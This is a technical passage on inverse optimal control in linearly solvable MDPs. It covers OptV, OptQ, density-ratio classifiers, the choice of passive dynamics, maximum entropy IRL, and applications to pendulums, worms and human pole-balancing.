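Steps 1 to 3 also work for average-cost and discounted problems, and only the formula for q changes. In a discounted problem the transitions give γv rather than v, so step 4 has to divide by γ first. If the observer assumed a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the same counts would give costs of 1.35 for A and 1.20 for B. These costs fit the data as well as the earlier ones, as the section on uniqueness discusses.

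### From errors in v to errors in q

The costs in the table are accurate because the table uses expected counts, rounded to whole numbers. Counts from a real sample would vary. In this example the formula for q(B) reduces to −log(2r) − log(s/(1 − s)), where r is the share of departures from B that go back to A and s is the share of departures from A that go to B. With 1,000 departures from each state, the standard error of q(B) is 0.17, mostly because of sampling variation in the 41 returns from B to A. With 35 returns, one standard deviation fewer, the estimated cost of B would have been 1.17. The standard error for the cost of A is only 0.07 because that cost depends on the more common event of staying in A.

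The precision depends on how often the demonstrator makes the less desirable move. With only 20 departures from B, there is a 43% chance that none of them goes back to A. If that happens, the best-fitting v(A) and the estimated cost of B are both infinite.

More generally, if the estimate of v is off by a small amount e(x) in each state, then the error in q is approximately

$$e(x) - \sum_{x'} u(x'|x)\,e(x')$$

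The error in q at x is the error in v at x minus the average error in v one step later. Errors that neighbouring states share therefore cancel, while an error in a single state passes to q in full. This matters most in long tasks. If a state is a hundred steps from the goal and each step costs 1, an error of one per cent in v at that state alone is as large as the cost we want to estimate. Short time steps cause a similar problem. When a step lasts h seconds, the state cost per step is h times the cost per second, so converting to a cost per second multiplies an isolated error in v by 1/h.

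States without data cause two problems. If the demonstrator could have moved to a state in one step but never did, raising v there always improves the fit, so the estimate goes to infinity. If a state was not a possible next state in any observed transition, its v does not appear in L and can take any value. Todorov's first test of the method, on the car that has to cross a valley and park, left blank every state where no transition had landed. Gaps in v also cause gaps in q, because computing a state's cost requires the values of all its possible next states.

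### The 2010 experiments

Dvijotham and Todorov's first experiment used a grid world with obstacles. The grid world was an ordinary MDP, not an LMDP, so OptV assumed the wrong model of the demonstrator. The agent could try to move to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally. Each move succeeded with probability 0.9 and otherwise took the agent to one of the other neighbouring cells at random. The cost depended only on the state, and the discount factor was 0.5. They compared OptV with earlier methods by Ng and Russell (2000), Abbeel and Ng (2004), and Umar Syed and colleagues (2008).

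To apply OptV, Dvijotham and Todorov converted the MDP into an LMDP, much as Todorov had done for the machine repair problem. The conversion requires known transition probabilities and action costs, and as many actions in each state as there are possible next states. The resulting passive dynamics gave each neighbour equal probability. With such dynamics, maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning gives the same answer as OptV, but it took about 20 times as long. OptV was also substantially faster than the three other methods at every grid size.

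The cost of OptV's policy was 6% above optimal on a grid of size 9 and 0.3% above on a grid of size 40. The methods of Abbeel and of Syed recovered the optimal policy exactly, as theory guarantees, but gave no cost function. Ng and Russell's method gave a cost function, but the value function it implied looked quite different from the true one, while OptV's was very similar to it.

All four methods received the true visitation frequencies, which amounts to an infinite sample. The experiment therefore shows that the wrong model did little harm here, but not how many demonstrations OptV needs. With a discount factor of 0.5, a cost ten steps ahead also counts for about a thousandth of an immediate one, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal errors that build up over long tasks.

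The second experiment was a pendulum that had to reach a small region around the upright position at low speed, on a 70-by-70 grid of angles and velocities. This time the problem was a true LMDP, and the algorithms again received the exact optimal transition probabilities. OptV recovered the optimal policy with a relative error below one in a billion, at an average cost of 13.06. Abbeel's method had an average cost of 41.15 and Syed's 57.21, and both ran orders of magnitude slower. These two methods need a list of actions, and to limit the running time Dvijotham and Todorov gave Abbeel's only 10 actions and Syed's 70. Some of the gap may be due to those coarse lists. OptV's near-perfect result mainly confirms that it correctly inverts its own model.

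The published comparisons from both experiments cover policies, value functions and running times, but not the error in q, which can be large even when v looks right. The demonstrators were computer programs that behaved optimally, and the algorithm was given the dynamics of their environments.

### Continuous states and adaptive features

When the states are continuous, it is impossible to have a separate v for each one, so the usual approach is to write v as a weighted sum of *features*, which are fixed functions of the state. L is still convex in the weights. But OptV needs features that describe the total future cost, and these are harder to design than features of the immediate cost. A researcher modelling driving can easily list immediate costs such as time, fuel and distance from the centre of the lane, but there are no similarly obvious features for the total cost of the rest of the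 journey. Dvijotham and Todorov reply that methods with cost features also have to solve the forward problem, which for large problems requires features for values or policies anyway.

OptVA learns the features from the data. Each feature is a bell-shaped (Gaussian) bump over part of the state space, normalised so that the features add up to 1 everywhere. The algorithm alternates between two levels. The inner level finds the best weights for the current bumps, which is a convex problem. The outer level moves and reshapes the bumps to improve the fit. This outer problem is not convex, so the starting point matters. OptVA places the first bumps by clustering the observed states, on the reasoning that an optimal controller spends its time in the good parts of the state space, where v needs the most detail. Placing the bumps is much harder in the forward problem, where there are no demonstrations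 to show which states matter.

The test task was to swing a pendulum like a metronome, at a constant speed in either direction. The algorithms received 12,000 transitions, which would average only two or three per cell on a 70-by-70 grid. A lookup table with one value per cell did poorly. With 10 bump-shaped basis functions, OptVA's estimate vaguely resembled the true value function at first, and became quite accurate after the algorithm adapted the basis functions.

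OptVA also has a bottleneck when states are continuous. The sum inside the logarithm becomes an integral over all possible next states, which OptVA computes on a small grid around the expected next state. This works in two dimensions but not in many, so Dvijotham and Todorov suggested using special formulas for Gaussian integrals instead. *Multiscale Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Diffusion Wavelets* (2016) keeps the linearly solvable framework but uses different features, built from functions that describe the state space at several levels of detail.

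### Replacing the integral with a classifier

Eiji Uchibe and Kenji Doya, who study learning in brains and robots in Japan, found a way to avoid the integral. It appears in *Inverse reinforcement learning by density ratio estimation*, a patent first filed in 2014. Taking the logarithm of the optimal transition probabilities and using the Bellman equation gives

$$-\log\frac{u(x'|x)}{p(x'|x)} = q(x) + \gamma v(x') - v(x)$$

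The right-hand side is linear in q and v and no longer contains the integral. In the example above, with γ = 1, the demonstrator stays in A with probability 0.184, compared with 0.5 under the passive dynamics. Because the state does not change, the two values cancel and the equation gives q(A) = log(0.5/0.184) = 1.00. The transition from B to A gives q(B) + v(A) − v(B) = log(0.5/0.041) = 2.50. The other two transitions give two more equations, and with v(G) = 0 the four equations determine the four unknowns.

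In larger problems, the method first estimates the ratio on the left and then fits q and v by least squares. To estimate the ratio, it trains a classifier to distinguish the demonstrator's transitions from those of the uncontrolled system, which requires no model of either distribution. If the classifier's probabilities are right, its odds that a transition came from the demonstrator equal the ratio of the two probabilities, after a correction for the sizes of the two sets and how often each visits the transition's starting state. The least-squares step penalises the weights of the cost features so that many become zero, which makes the cost easier to interpret.

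The patent compares four versions of this method with two versions of OptV on a simulated pendulum, with 300 transitions in each of the two sets. The tests used three cost functions and two kinds of passive dynamics. All four versions recovered the cost more accurately than OptV in every setting, and the one with a logistic-regression classifier did best. Unlike the 2010 experiments, these tests measure the error in q directly, from a small sample. OptV had to estimate the passive dynamics from the same 300 transitions, so the result also reflects its dependence on knowing p.

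Cross-validation in this test picked out the true discount factor, about 0.94, whereas the A-B-G counts fit γ = 1 and γ = 0.9 equally well. Cross-validation could presumably identify it here because the pendulum's cost had to be a combination of a limited set of features, and a wrong discount factor would require a more complicated cost.

*Model-Free Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Logistic Regression* (Uchibe, 2017) replaced the hand-made features with neural networks for the reward and the value function, and trained them as parts of the classifier. *Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial One-Class Classification* (Kishikawa and Arai, 2021) combined that method with one-class classification, which learns to recognise a single kind of example.

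### Tests on people

Uchibe and Doya also applied the method to data from seven people who balanced a pole by moving its base. Each person had 15 trials with a long pole (73 cm) and 15 with a short one (29 cm). A trial ended when the pole had stayed upright for three seconds, or after 40 seconds. The recordings contain the angle of the pole, the position of the base and their speeds, but not the forces that people applied. LMDP methods don't need the forces, only the sequence of states. Uchibe and Doya used the same random policy for everyone to represent the uncontrolled system.

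The patent's analysis covers the five people who managed the task. To test a recovered cost, the researchers computed the optimal behaviour for it and measured how well that behaviour predicted held-out trials. For Subject 4, the cost estimated from that person's own long-pole data best predicted the long-pole trials. For Subject 7, the cost estimated from the long-pole data best predicted the trials with both poles.

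Uchibe and Doya (2020), in *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters*, reanalysed the data from all seven people with a method that alternates between estimating the reward and improving a policy for it. The reward step uses two classifiers, one for states and one for transitions. When they set up the transition classifier as in the 2017 method, the learned policies predicted the held-back trials better than three imitation methods did. Subject 4 again seemed to follow different rewards with the two poles, while Subject 7, the best performer, seemed to follow similar ones.

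The predictions on new trials are good evidence that the method captures something stable about each person, but it is less clear whether it captures what the person wants. Everyone had the same goal with both poles, so it would be odd if Subject 4, who did badly with the short pole, valued different things when holding it. Because the model assumes that everyone acts optimally for some cost, a lack of skill may show up as a difference in preferences. The 2020 method also loses one of OptV's advantages, because it needs a simulator of the pole and solves the forward problem as it runs.

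The uncontrolled data don't have to come from a random policy. Uchibe's seminar slides on forward and inverse reinforcement learning, *確率推論による順・逆強化学習*, describe an experiment in which a rat learned to press the right lever in response to a tone. The researchers recorded the rat's behaviour before and after it learned the task, so its earlier behaviour could serve as the baseline.

### Agents that choose actions

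Garrabe, Jesawada and colleagues (2023), in *On Convex Data-Driven Inverse Optimal Control for Nonlinear, Non-stationary and Stochastic Systems*, keep the problem convex without giving the agent an LMDP's control over chance events such as the park gate. Their agent chooses an action a, and the world then draws the next state from p(x'|x,a). In the simplest case the agent pays only for departing from a default policy π₀, and the optimal policy is

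$$\pi(a|x) \propto \pi_0(a|x)\exp\left(-\sum_{x'} p(x'|x,a)\,v(x')\right)$$

The exponent is the expected value of v, which is linear in v, so the negative log-likelihood still consists of linear terms and logarithms of sums of exponentials and is convex for the same reason as in OptV. The observer does need to see the actions. The cost and the dynamics can change over time, but the general version gives each observed step its own set of weights, so each set is estimated from a single observation.

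In the experiments, Garrabe and colleagues use a simpler version in which the cost stays the same and the demonstrator looks only one step ahead. The total future cost is then the cost of the next state, so estimating one gives the other, and the second half of OptV is unnecessary. On a simulated pendulum with about 300 observations, their method took 40 seconds on average, while maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning took 28 minutes and a related method for infinite horizons took 25 minutes. The new method's cost was also closer to the original, with a KL divergence of 0.0016 between the normalised cost functions, compared with 0.12 and 0.0047 for the other two. But the new method assumes a demonstrator that looks one step ahead, as this one did, while the other two assume one that plans further, so the results are weak evidence of how the methods compare on demonstrators who plan.

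They also recorded small wheeled robots driving to a target from four starting points, recovered a cost from the recordings, and used it to drive the robots from new starting points. The robots reached the target, and in a second version they avoided obstacles on the way. The demonstrations again came from the researchers' own controller.

Wang, Zhang and Ringh (2025), in *Consistent inverse optimal control for discrete-time nonlinear stochastic systems*, also search for the value function and the cost without solving the forward problem, but for a demonstrator who makes no mistakes. For the true cost ℓ and value function v, the quantity

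$$\ell(x,a) + \gamma\,E[v(x')] - v(x)$$

is zero for the optimal action and never negative for any other. The method looks for a v and a weighted sum of known cost features that keep this quantity non-negative everywhere and as close to zero as possible on the observed actions. With polynomials for v, this becomes a convex problem. Wang and colleagues prove that with more data and higher-degree polynomials, the demonstrator's behaviour becomes optimal for the recovered cost. No comparable guarantee accompanied OptV with learned features. The price is that the model has no room for noisy choices: the proof assumes that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state.

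*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Using Just Classification And A Few Regressions* (2025) returns to noisy choices and shows that the maximum-likelihood solution satisfies a linear equation. In a softmax model, the logarithm of an action's probability is proportional to the difference between the value of taking it and the value of the state. A standard classifier can estimate the probabilities from the observed choices, and regression can then solve the linear equation for the values. The density-ratio method splits the problem in the same way, but this method applies to ordinary actions and works with any modern classifier or regression method.

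## Choosing the passive dynamics

The costs that OptV returns depend on the choice of passive dynamics p. In the three-state example, the observer assumed that an uncontrolled agent in A moves to B half the time. If the observer instead assumes that it does so with probability 0.816, as often as the demonstrator did, the moves out of A are what would have happened anyway, so they no longer count as evidence that A is costly. The best-fitting v(A) is still 3.15, because it depends only on the moves out of B, but v(B) rises from 1.66 to 3.15. The estimated cost of A falls from 1.00 to 0, and that of B rises from 1.01 to 2.50.

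Other assumptions about A give other costs from the same 2,000 transitions. The default at B is half and half in every row:

| Default chance of moving from A to B | Estimated cost of A | Estimated cost of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.47 | −0.37 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| 0.816 | 0.00 | 2.50 |
| 0.9 | −0.61 | 3.21 |

All four defaults reproduce the observed frequencies exactly, so we cannot use these data to choose between them. In the first row, B looks attractive because the demonstrator goes there much more often than the default does. In the last row, A has a negative cost because an uncontrolled agent that left A nine times in ten would stay there less than the demonstrator did.

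The size of these shifts follows from the equation behind the density-ratio method. Replacing p with a new default p' adds log(p'/p) to q(x) + v(x') − v(x). When the agent stays in A, the two values cancel, so the cost of A changes by log(0.184/0.5) = −1.00 regardless of how the demonstrator behaves. A wrong default is therefore a serious problem when the true costs are around one nat per step, but a minor one when they are much larger.

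Dvijotham and Todorov suggest that, in later work, an observer could estimate the default p from the same data, using the term that OptV drops from the likelihood and some regularising assumptions. The estimate would depend mostly on those assumptions. Without them, no default fits better than the observed behaviour itself, and if the default equals the behaviour in every state, every cost is zero.

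The choice of default matters when the costs are transferred to a different agent, but not when they are used to predict how the same demonstrator will respond to a change in state costs. Suppose A becomes one nat costlier. Under the half-and-half default, the predicted probability that the demonstrator stays in A is 0.5 × e^−2 = 0.068. Under the default of 0.816, it is 0.184 × e^−1, which is also 0.068. The predictions agree for any change in state costs and any two defaults that fit the data exactly. But if a robot whose own default is half and half adopts the costs inferred under the 0.816 default, 0 and 2.50, it will stay in A half the time, while the demonstrator stayed 18% of the time. To reproduce the demonstrator's behavior, the robot would need that default as well as the costs.

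### Candidates for the default

In discrete problems, Todorov usually uses a random walk over the neighbouring states as the passive dynamics. This needs no data and favours no state, so every regularity in the behaviour has to come from the costs. It suits problems such as finding a path through a network, where nothing moves by itself. (Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning has a built-in uniform default, as the next section explains.) In *Efficient Learning in Linearly Solvable MDP Models*, Li and Schrater instead average the transition probabilities of all available actions, so the passive dynamics include the chance that an action misfires.

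The weakness of a random walk is that it depends on how the analyst divides the world into states. Suppose the analyst splits B into two halves, each with the same exits as before. An agent in A now has three next states instead of two, so its chance of staying under the random walk falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The cost inferred from the same behaviour then falls from 1.00 to 0.59 for A and rises from 1.01 to 1.70 for each half of B, although nothing in the world has changed.

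Physical drift is the natural choice of passive dynamics for a body that moves through space. A leg, for example, swings forward under its own weight, and a good controller exploits this. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning*, Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues (2018) made this choice when they applied OptV to the worm *C. elegans*. They put 80 to 150 worms at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end and tracked them for an hour. A worm's state was the temperature it felt and the rate at which that temperature was changing. Under the passive dynamics, a worm kept moving as before, so the temperature kept changing at the same rate, with some random noise.

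With this default, a worm that keeps crawling towards the warm end gives no evidence that it likes warmth, whereas under a random walk its momentum would look like a preference. Worms that had grown up with food at 20°C turned out to value being at 20°C, and to value warming when they were colder and cooling when they were hotter. Starved worms avoided 20°C and seemed to ignore the rate of change. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the width of the noise by cross-validation on the same recordings, without observing goalless worms. In a Gaussian model, doubling the standard deviation of the noise cuts the control cost of a given deviation to a quarter, so the behaviour under study helped determine the control cost of departing from the default.

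When the drift is unknown, it can be estimated from data. *Evaluation of linearly solvable Markov decision process with dynamic model learning* uses least squares to fit a model of a wheeled robot's movements, recorded while the robot drove around under a fixed random policy. The robot then used the model to reach a battery pack. In a simulated pendulum task, even a crude linear model was enough to swing the pole up, although at a higher total cost. The paper sets the size of the noise by hand.

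A third candidate is behaviour recorded without the goal, like the rat's behaviour before it learned to press the lever. This default comes from the same body in the same surroundings, so the comparison isolates what the goal adds. However, it may miss many of the situations that arise when the goal is present. Uchibe found that an Atari player who pressed buttons at random lost early and never reached most of the situations in which people played. He therefore took one random action from every situation that three human players had reached. This method provides default behaviour in the relevant situations, but it requires a game or simulator that can return to any state. In KL-regularised fine-tuning, the default is a base language model, and developers penalise the tuned model for departing from the base model's probabilities.

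The default can also be a habit. In *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, Piray and Daw (2021) let it drift slowly towards the agent's recent choices. This may be the most realistic option for a person with a strong routine, but it makes the inverse problem harder. A commuter who drives the usual route every day matches the habitual default perfectly, so the inferred costs are all zero. The observer needs data from one occasion to establish the habit and from another when the commuter wants something different.

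### Embedding a problem with named actions

Many problems come with a list of actions and no passive dynamics. Todorov's embedding constructs the default by keeping the cost of every action the same. If p̃(x'|x,a) are the transition probabilities of action a, then q and p have to satisfy

$$q(x) + KL(\tilde p(\cdot|x,a)\,\|\,p(\cdot|x)) = \ell(x,a) \quad \text{for every action } a$$

For example, an agent in state A might have two actions. "Go" costs 1.5 and leads to B with probability 0.9 and back to A with probability 0.1. "Wait" costs 1 and leads back to A with probability 0.9 and to B with probability 0.1.

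1. Add to each action's cost the entropy of its outcomes, which is 0.325 nats for both. This gives 1.825 and 1.325.
2. Define c(x') = q − log p(x') and solve 0.9c(B) + 0.1c(A) = 1.825 together with 0.1c(B) + 0.9c(A) = 1.325. The solution is c(B) = 1.888 and c(A) = 1.263.
3. The probabilities must add up to 1, so q = −log(e^−1.888 + e^−1.263) = 0.83. The default then moves to B with probability 0.35 and stays in A with probability 0.65.

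Under this default, "go" has a control cost of 0.67 and "wait" has a control cost of 0.17. Adding 0.83 to each recovers the original costs of 1.5 and 1. The lower-cost action is now the more likely default. The rule is simpler when each action has one certain outcome. Dvijotham and Todorov show that the default probability of each outcome is then proportional to exp(−cost of the action).

The agent in the embedded problem has more choices than in the original one. It may choose any probabilities, including moving to B with certainty at a total cost of 1.89, which no listed action allows, so it has to go back to the closest listed action at the end. In the machine-repair problem, the embedded and true cost-to-go had an R-squared of 0.993 over 5,000 combinations of wear and time, and the resulting policy was only 0.9% worse than the optimal one.

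An R-squared of 0.993 is good for a forward problem, but it still leaves errors about 8% as large as the spread of the values. These errors matter more in an inverse problem, because q comes from differences between neighbouring values. Todorov had no error bounds even for the forward problem, and Dvijotham and Todorov write that there are no guarantees on the quality of the recovered solution.

The equations may also have no solution or more than one. Todorov notes that an exact embedding may not exist when a state has more actions than possible next states. When a state has fewer actions than possible next states, many defaults match the costs equally well. The machine had ten repair levels and, away from the ends of the scale, 18 possible next states, so the costs alone did not determine its default.

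In an inverse problem the observer does not know ℓ(x,a), so Dvijotham and Todorov assume that it is the sum of an unknown state cost l(x) and a known action cost r(a). The equations then determine p and the difference l(x) − q(x). In the example, an observer who knows only that "go" has an action cost 0.5 higher than "wait" recovers the same default, 0.35 and 0.65, and finds that the original state cost is 0.17 higher than q. OptV can then estimate q from the demonstrations. Knowing the action costs is a strong requirement, though. If the observer doesn't know how much more tiring it is to go than to wait, they again have to guess the default.

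### What the control cost says about a demonstrator

In an LMDP, every departure from the passive dynamics has a control cost, so a demonstrator who departs from them must gain something by it. The control cost of making an outcome certain is −log p, where p is the outcome's probability under the passive dynamics. This is 0.69 nats when p = 0.5, 2.30 when p = 0.1, and 4.61 when p = 0.01.

The control penalty depends only on the probabilities. If the default at A is half and half, raising the chance of moving to B to 82% incurs a penalty of 0.22 nats, and so does raising the chance of staying to 82%. If B is at the top of a steep hill, these penalties should differ for a human walker, because climbing takes more effort than staying. The analyst can account for this by giving B a lower default probability, which raises the penalty for the climb. An analyst who keeps the uniform default will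 find that people avoid B and mistake their dislike of the climb for dislike of B.

The KL cost also makes the optimal agent prefer states with several good options. In Todorov's example, each step through a network costs 1 and the default is a random walk. At one node every exit is equally good, so the optimal agent follows the random walk and has no control cost. At another node only one exit is good, and choosing it has a control cost of 0.6. A demonstrator who heads for the first node may therefore be avoiding the need to pick a particular exit. An observer who assumed an ordinary MDP would have to explain the same choice by a lower cost at that node.

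The most restrictive assumption, as Dvijotham and Todorov put it in their 2012 chapter, is that anything the control law can accomplish could also happen by chance, however unlikely, and vice versa. The second half of this assumption let the walker in the model control the park gate. Piray and Daw construct an example in which the same error affects an earlier choice. A player first chooses between two rooms. In the first room, the player gains 10 or loses 10 with equal chance, whatever they do, so the room is worth 0 on average. The second room is worth somewhat more. A linear model assumes that the player can bias the gamble. With the control cost at full weight, it values the first room at log(0.5e^10 + 0.5e^−10) = 9.31, so the player in the model chooses the first room over the better second one.

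In the inverse problem, an observer sees real players in the first room gain and lose equally often. If the default is also half and half, their behavior does not depart from it, so OptV assigns the same value to both outcomes. This wrongly implies that the players do not care whether they win or lose.

Li and Schrater write that discrete problems satisfy the condition on noise and control naturally. This is true in the formal sense that an average over all actions allows every transition that any action can produce, but a real agent may not be able to produce every mixture of those transitions. Their algorithm solves the linear equation, then picks the real action whose outcomes have the highest average desirability. It worked well in small grid worlds where one move in five went in an unintended direction. But because it picks actions after computing the values, it cannot correct an inflated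 value like that of the first room. Dvijotham and Todorov, in *Linearly Solvable Markov Games*, extend the linear theory to certain two-player games and state that this version can apply to any noisy dynamical system. For the inverse problem, the simpler remedy is a model in which the demonstrator chooses actions, like that of Garrabe and colleagues.

### Effort or information

In continuous time, the KL cost is a quadratic energy cost, so it is natural to interpret it as physical effort. This interpretation suits moving an arm or driving a car better than choosing between two equally easy buttons.

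The alternative is to read it as the cost of processing information. KL divergence measures how much longer a message gets when its code assumes the wrong probabilities. For the walker who splits 95–5 between gate and road, the 0.49 nats given earlier (0.71 bits) are the average extra length of a report whose code assumes an even split. Pedro Ortega and Daniel Braun developed this idea into a theory of bounded rationality. A decision maker starts from a prior policy, which requires no thought, and can move to a better one by processing information, at a cost proportional to the KL divergence between the two. Someone with little time or attention pays more per nat and stays closer to the prior. (The price of a nat is a matter for the section on scale.)

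The mathematics is the same whether the control cost is physical or informational, but the two call for different passive dynamics. If the cost is physical, the passive dynamics should describe how the body would move without force. If it is informational, they should describe what the person would do without thinking, which is more like a habit than a random walk.

The information reading also explains why habits would be useful. Suppose a person goes left 95% of the time in one task and right 95% of the time in another. With an even default, each task requires 0.49 nats. If the first task comes up nine times in ten, the default that requires the least information on average is the person's average behaviour, which is to go left 86% of the time. The average then falls to 0.21 nats, with 0.04 for the common task and 1.68 for the rare one.

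### Defaults in people and animals

Piray and Daw propose that the brain plans with something like an LMDP, in a model they call *linear reinforcement learning*. The brain stores one map of how states connect under a default policy, and the linear equation lets it reuse that map when goals change. They compare this with the *successor representation*, an older proposal in which the stored map describes where the animal's current policy will lead, and so goes out of date when the best policy changes. In one experiment they discuss, people learned routes to several end points and then found out that one they had avoided now carried a large reward. They often changed their first move at once, although they had never practised the new route. Linear reinforcement learning also makes this change, but a successor map learned under the old policy leads to the wrong choice.

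Recordings from grid cells, which fire in a regular pattern as an animal moves through space, provide similar evidence. In one study, adding walls that turned an open box into a hairpin maze changed the cells' firing patterns. When rats instead learned to run the same hairpin path without walls, the patterns stayed as they were in the open box. The unchanged patterns are what one would expect if the cells encoded a map under a fixed default, because learning the path changed the rats' behaviour but not their possible movements.

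Other findings suggest a default that practice can shift. In the Stroop task, people see the name of one colour printed in another and have to name the ink colour. They make errors because reading is the more practised response. Piray and Daw treat reading as the likelier action under the default, which makes naming the ink costly. The model also predicts fewer errors when correct answers earn money, as an experiment with 20 participants had found. In a study that bears on the form of the cost, a signal that had come before a certain food made rats press the lever for that food even when they were full. In the model, an agent with nothing to gain follows the default exactly, so the signal should still influence the rats when the food is no longer rewarding.

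*Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* also treats controlled behaviour as a departure from habit. It discusses patients with prefrontal cortex damage who, when they failed to reach a new destination, had often gone to a familiar one instead.

Most of this evidence consists of simulations that reproduce the pattern of earlier results. Piray and Daw point out that the errors and biases reflect only the control cost, so a model with the same cost and no planning would show them too. The default also has to stay fixed to explain the grid cells but change with practice to explain the Stroop errors. Piray and Daw reconcile these requirements by letting it change slowly, which is possible but makes the theory harder to refute.

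Some later work favours the successor representation. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* compared simulated learners with rats in a maze whose barriers kept changing and with people in a virtual version of it. The routes of both species most resembled those of a learner with a successor representation. The comparison did not directly test linear reinforcement learning, but it counts against the idea that animals plan with a map that is independent of their own past behaviour. What animals learn about a place before it contains any reward depends on how they moved while exploring, and *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* explains this dependence with a successor representation. A fixed default policy would not predict it, though one that follows the animal's habits might.

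Piray and Daw also predicted that, in tasks like the one with the two rooms, people would either make more mistakes or take longer to decide, because they fall back on a slower way of planning. When they published, they knew of no one who had tested this.

For inverse optimal control, this literature is better evidence that people and animals have defaults than a guide to which default to assume. Piray and Daw found that planning with a uniform default gave nearly optimal costs in simulated decision trees seven choices deep, and they argue that the choice of default matters little if rewards are large enough relative to control costs. But the choice matters a lot for inference at the scale of the three-state example, where it determined whether the demonstrator was inferred to mind being in A at all.

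## Recovering the cost directly, and what maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning inverts

OptV estimates the value function and computes the cost from it. Dvijotham and Todorov also derived OptQ, which searches for the state cost q directly. OptQ is slower, but it can use assumptions about the cost that are hard to express in terms of the value function. OptQ also shows which control problem maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) inverts.

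### Writing the likelihood in terms of the cost

Take minus the logarithm of the trajectory formula (passive probability times exp(−total state cost), divided by z at the start), drop the passive probability, which does not depend on q, and add over the recorded trips k:

$$L(q) = \sum_k \left(\log z(x_0^{(k)}) + \sum_t q(x_t^{(k)})\right)$$

Since log z = −v, each trip contributes the state cost the demonstrator incurred minus the lowest expected total cost from the same start. This difference is Nakano's suboptimality gap, except for the control cost of the observed behaviour, which does not depend on q. In an LMDP, maximizing the likelihood and minimizing the gap therefore select the same cost.

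The 2,000 transitions in the three-state example fit 959 trips to the goal, 775 starting in A and 184 in B. The objective is then

$$L(q) = 775\log z(A) + 184\log z(B) + 1000\,q(A) + 1000\,q(B)$$

Its derivative with respect to q(A) is the 1,000 observed visits to A minus the number predicted from the current costs. If both costs are zero, the demonstrator should behave passively and make 3,468 visits to A and 1,918 to B. Both costs therefore have to rise, to 1.00 and 1.01, where the predicted visits equal the observed ones. OptV gives the same estimates, and the two algorithms always agree when each state has its own free cost.

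L is convex in q for much the same reason that OptV's objective is convex in v. The desirability z(x₀) is the sum, over all paths to the goal, of each path's passive probability times exp(−total cost). A path's total cost is linear in q, so log z(x₀) is the logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions, which is convex. Dvijotham and Todorov prove this by expanding the matrix inverse in the formula for z into a series with one term for each path length.

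The convexity depends on having complete trips. If a recording stops at some state y before the goal, L gains a term −log z(y), which is concave in q. OptV does not need complete trips.

OptQ is slow because changing the cost at one state changes z at every state that can lead to it, so OptQ must solve the linear system again for each candidate q. Dvijotham and Todorov derived the gradient analytically but found the second derivatives too cumbersome, so they used BFGS, which approximates them from successive gradients.

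### When cost features are worth the extra computation

OptQ and OptV give different answers when the observer describes the cost or the value function with features, because a weighted sum of value features does not correspond to a weighted sum of cost features.

If the observer of the three-state example assumes that A and B have the same cost, OptQ has only one weight to fit. The best weight is 1.00, with a standard error of about 0.05, compared with standard errors of 0.07 for A and 0.17 for B when the costs are fitted separately. The nearest equivalent for OptV is to make the value proportional to the number of steps left, so that v(A) = 2w and v(B) = w. The best w is 1.53, and the formula for q then gives 1.04 for A and 0.89 for B. More data would not remove this error, because the true values, v(A) = 3.14 and v(B) = 1.65, are not in the ratio 2 to 1.

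Cost features matter most when the demonstrator pursues several goals. A driver's dislike of sharp turns is the same on every trip, but the remaining cost from a given junction depends on the destination. Ziebart and colleagues treat trips to different destinations as decision problems that differ only in the goal and fit one set of feature weights to all of them. OptV would need a separate value function for each destination, estimated only from the trips that end there.

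Costs also transfer better than value functions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that a learned reward can be used under new dynamics, whereas a value function may only suit dynamics similar to those in the data. OptV also returns a cost, but that cost inherits any error in the value features.

Levine and Koltun (2012) tested both kinds of feature in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*. The tasks were to move a point across a plane and to move the tip of a simulated arm, with a reward that had one peak surrounded by four pits. OptV generalised poorly to parts of the plane that the examples had not covered, and did no better on a two-link arm. Maximum entropy IRL, which needed a grid of states and actions, lost accuracy on the two-link arm and became intractable with three links. The test favoured cost features, since the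 25 supplied suited the true reward well. But this is often the case in practice, because cost features are easier to design.

Levine and Koltun's own method uses cost features but avoids solving the forward problem by comparing the demonstrated path only with nearby paths. It approximates their total reward by a quadratic function, so the sum over alternatives becomes a Gaussian integral with a known formula. The demonstrator then only needs to be locally optimal, like a driver who takes every turn perfectly on an unnecessarily long route. The method does not use the demonstrator's rejection of very different routes, even when it is informative.

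As a compromise for anyone who wants cost features, Dvijotham and Todorov suggest running OptV with whatever value features work, then fitting the cost features to the resulting q by linear regression.

### Maximum entropy IRL as density estimation

Ziebart and colleagues start from the features of paths rather than from a control problem. They describe each path ζ by its feature counts f(ζ), such as the miles of motorway and the number of left turns. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 that if the reward is a weighted sum of these features, a policy whose expected counts equal the demonstrator's earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. Many distributions over paths match the demonstrator's expected counts, and Ziebart and colleagues choose the one with the highest entropy.

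To find it, maximise −Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ) while requiring that the expected counts match and that the probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative to zero gives log P(ζ) = θ·f(ζ) + constant, where θ holds one multiplier for each feature. So

$$P(\zeta) = \frac{\exp(\theta\cdot f(\zeta))}{Z(\theta)}$$

The partition function Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all paths, and the multipliers θ act as reward weights. The method is ordinary density estimation, and it gives the normal distribution when the constraints are a mean and a variance.

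The θ that satisfies the constraints also maximises the likelihood of the demonstrations. The gradient of the log-likelihood is the observed feature counts minus the expected ones, and if each state has its own feature, these counts are the visits that OptQ compares. To compute the expected visits, the algorithm makes two passes:

1. Working backwards from the goal, it computes Z for each state by adding up exp(reward) × Z(next state) over the available actions.
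2. Each action's share of that sum is its probability. Working forwards from the start, the algorithm uses these probabilities to find how often the model visits each state.

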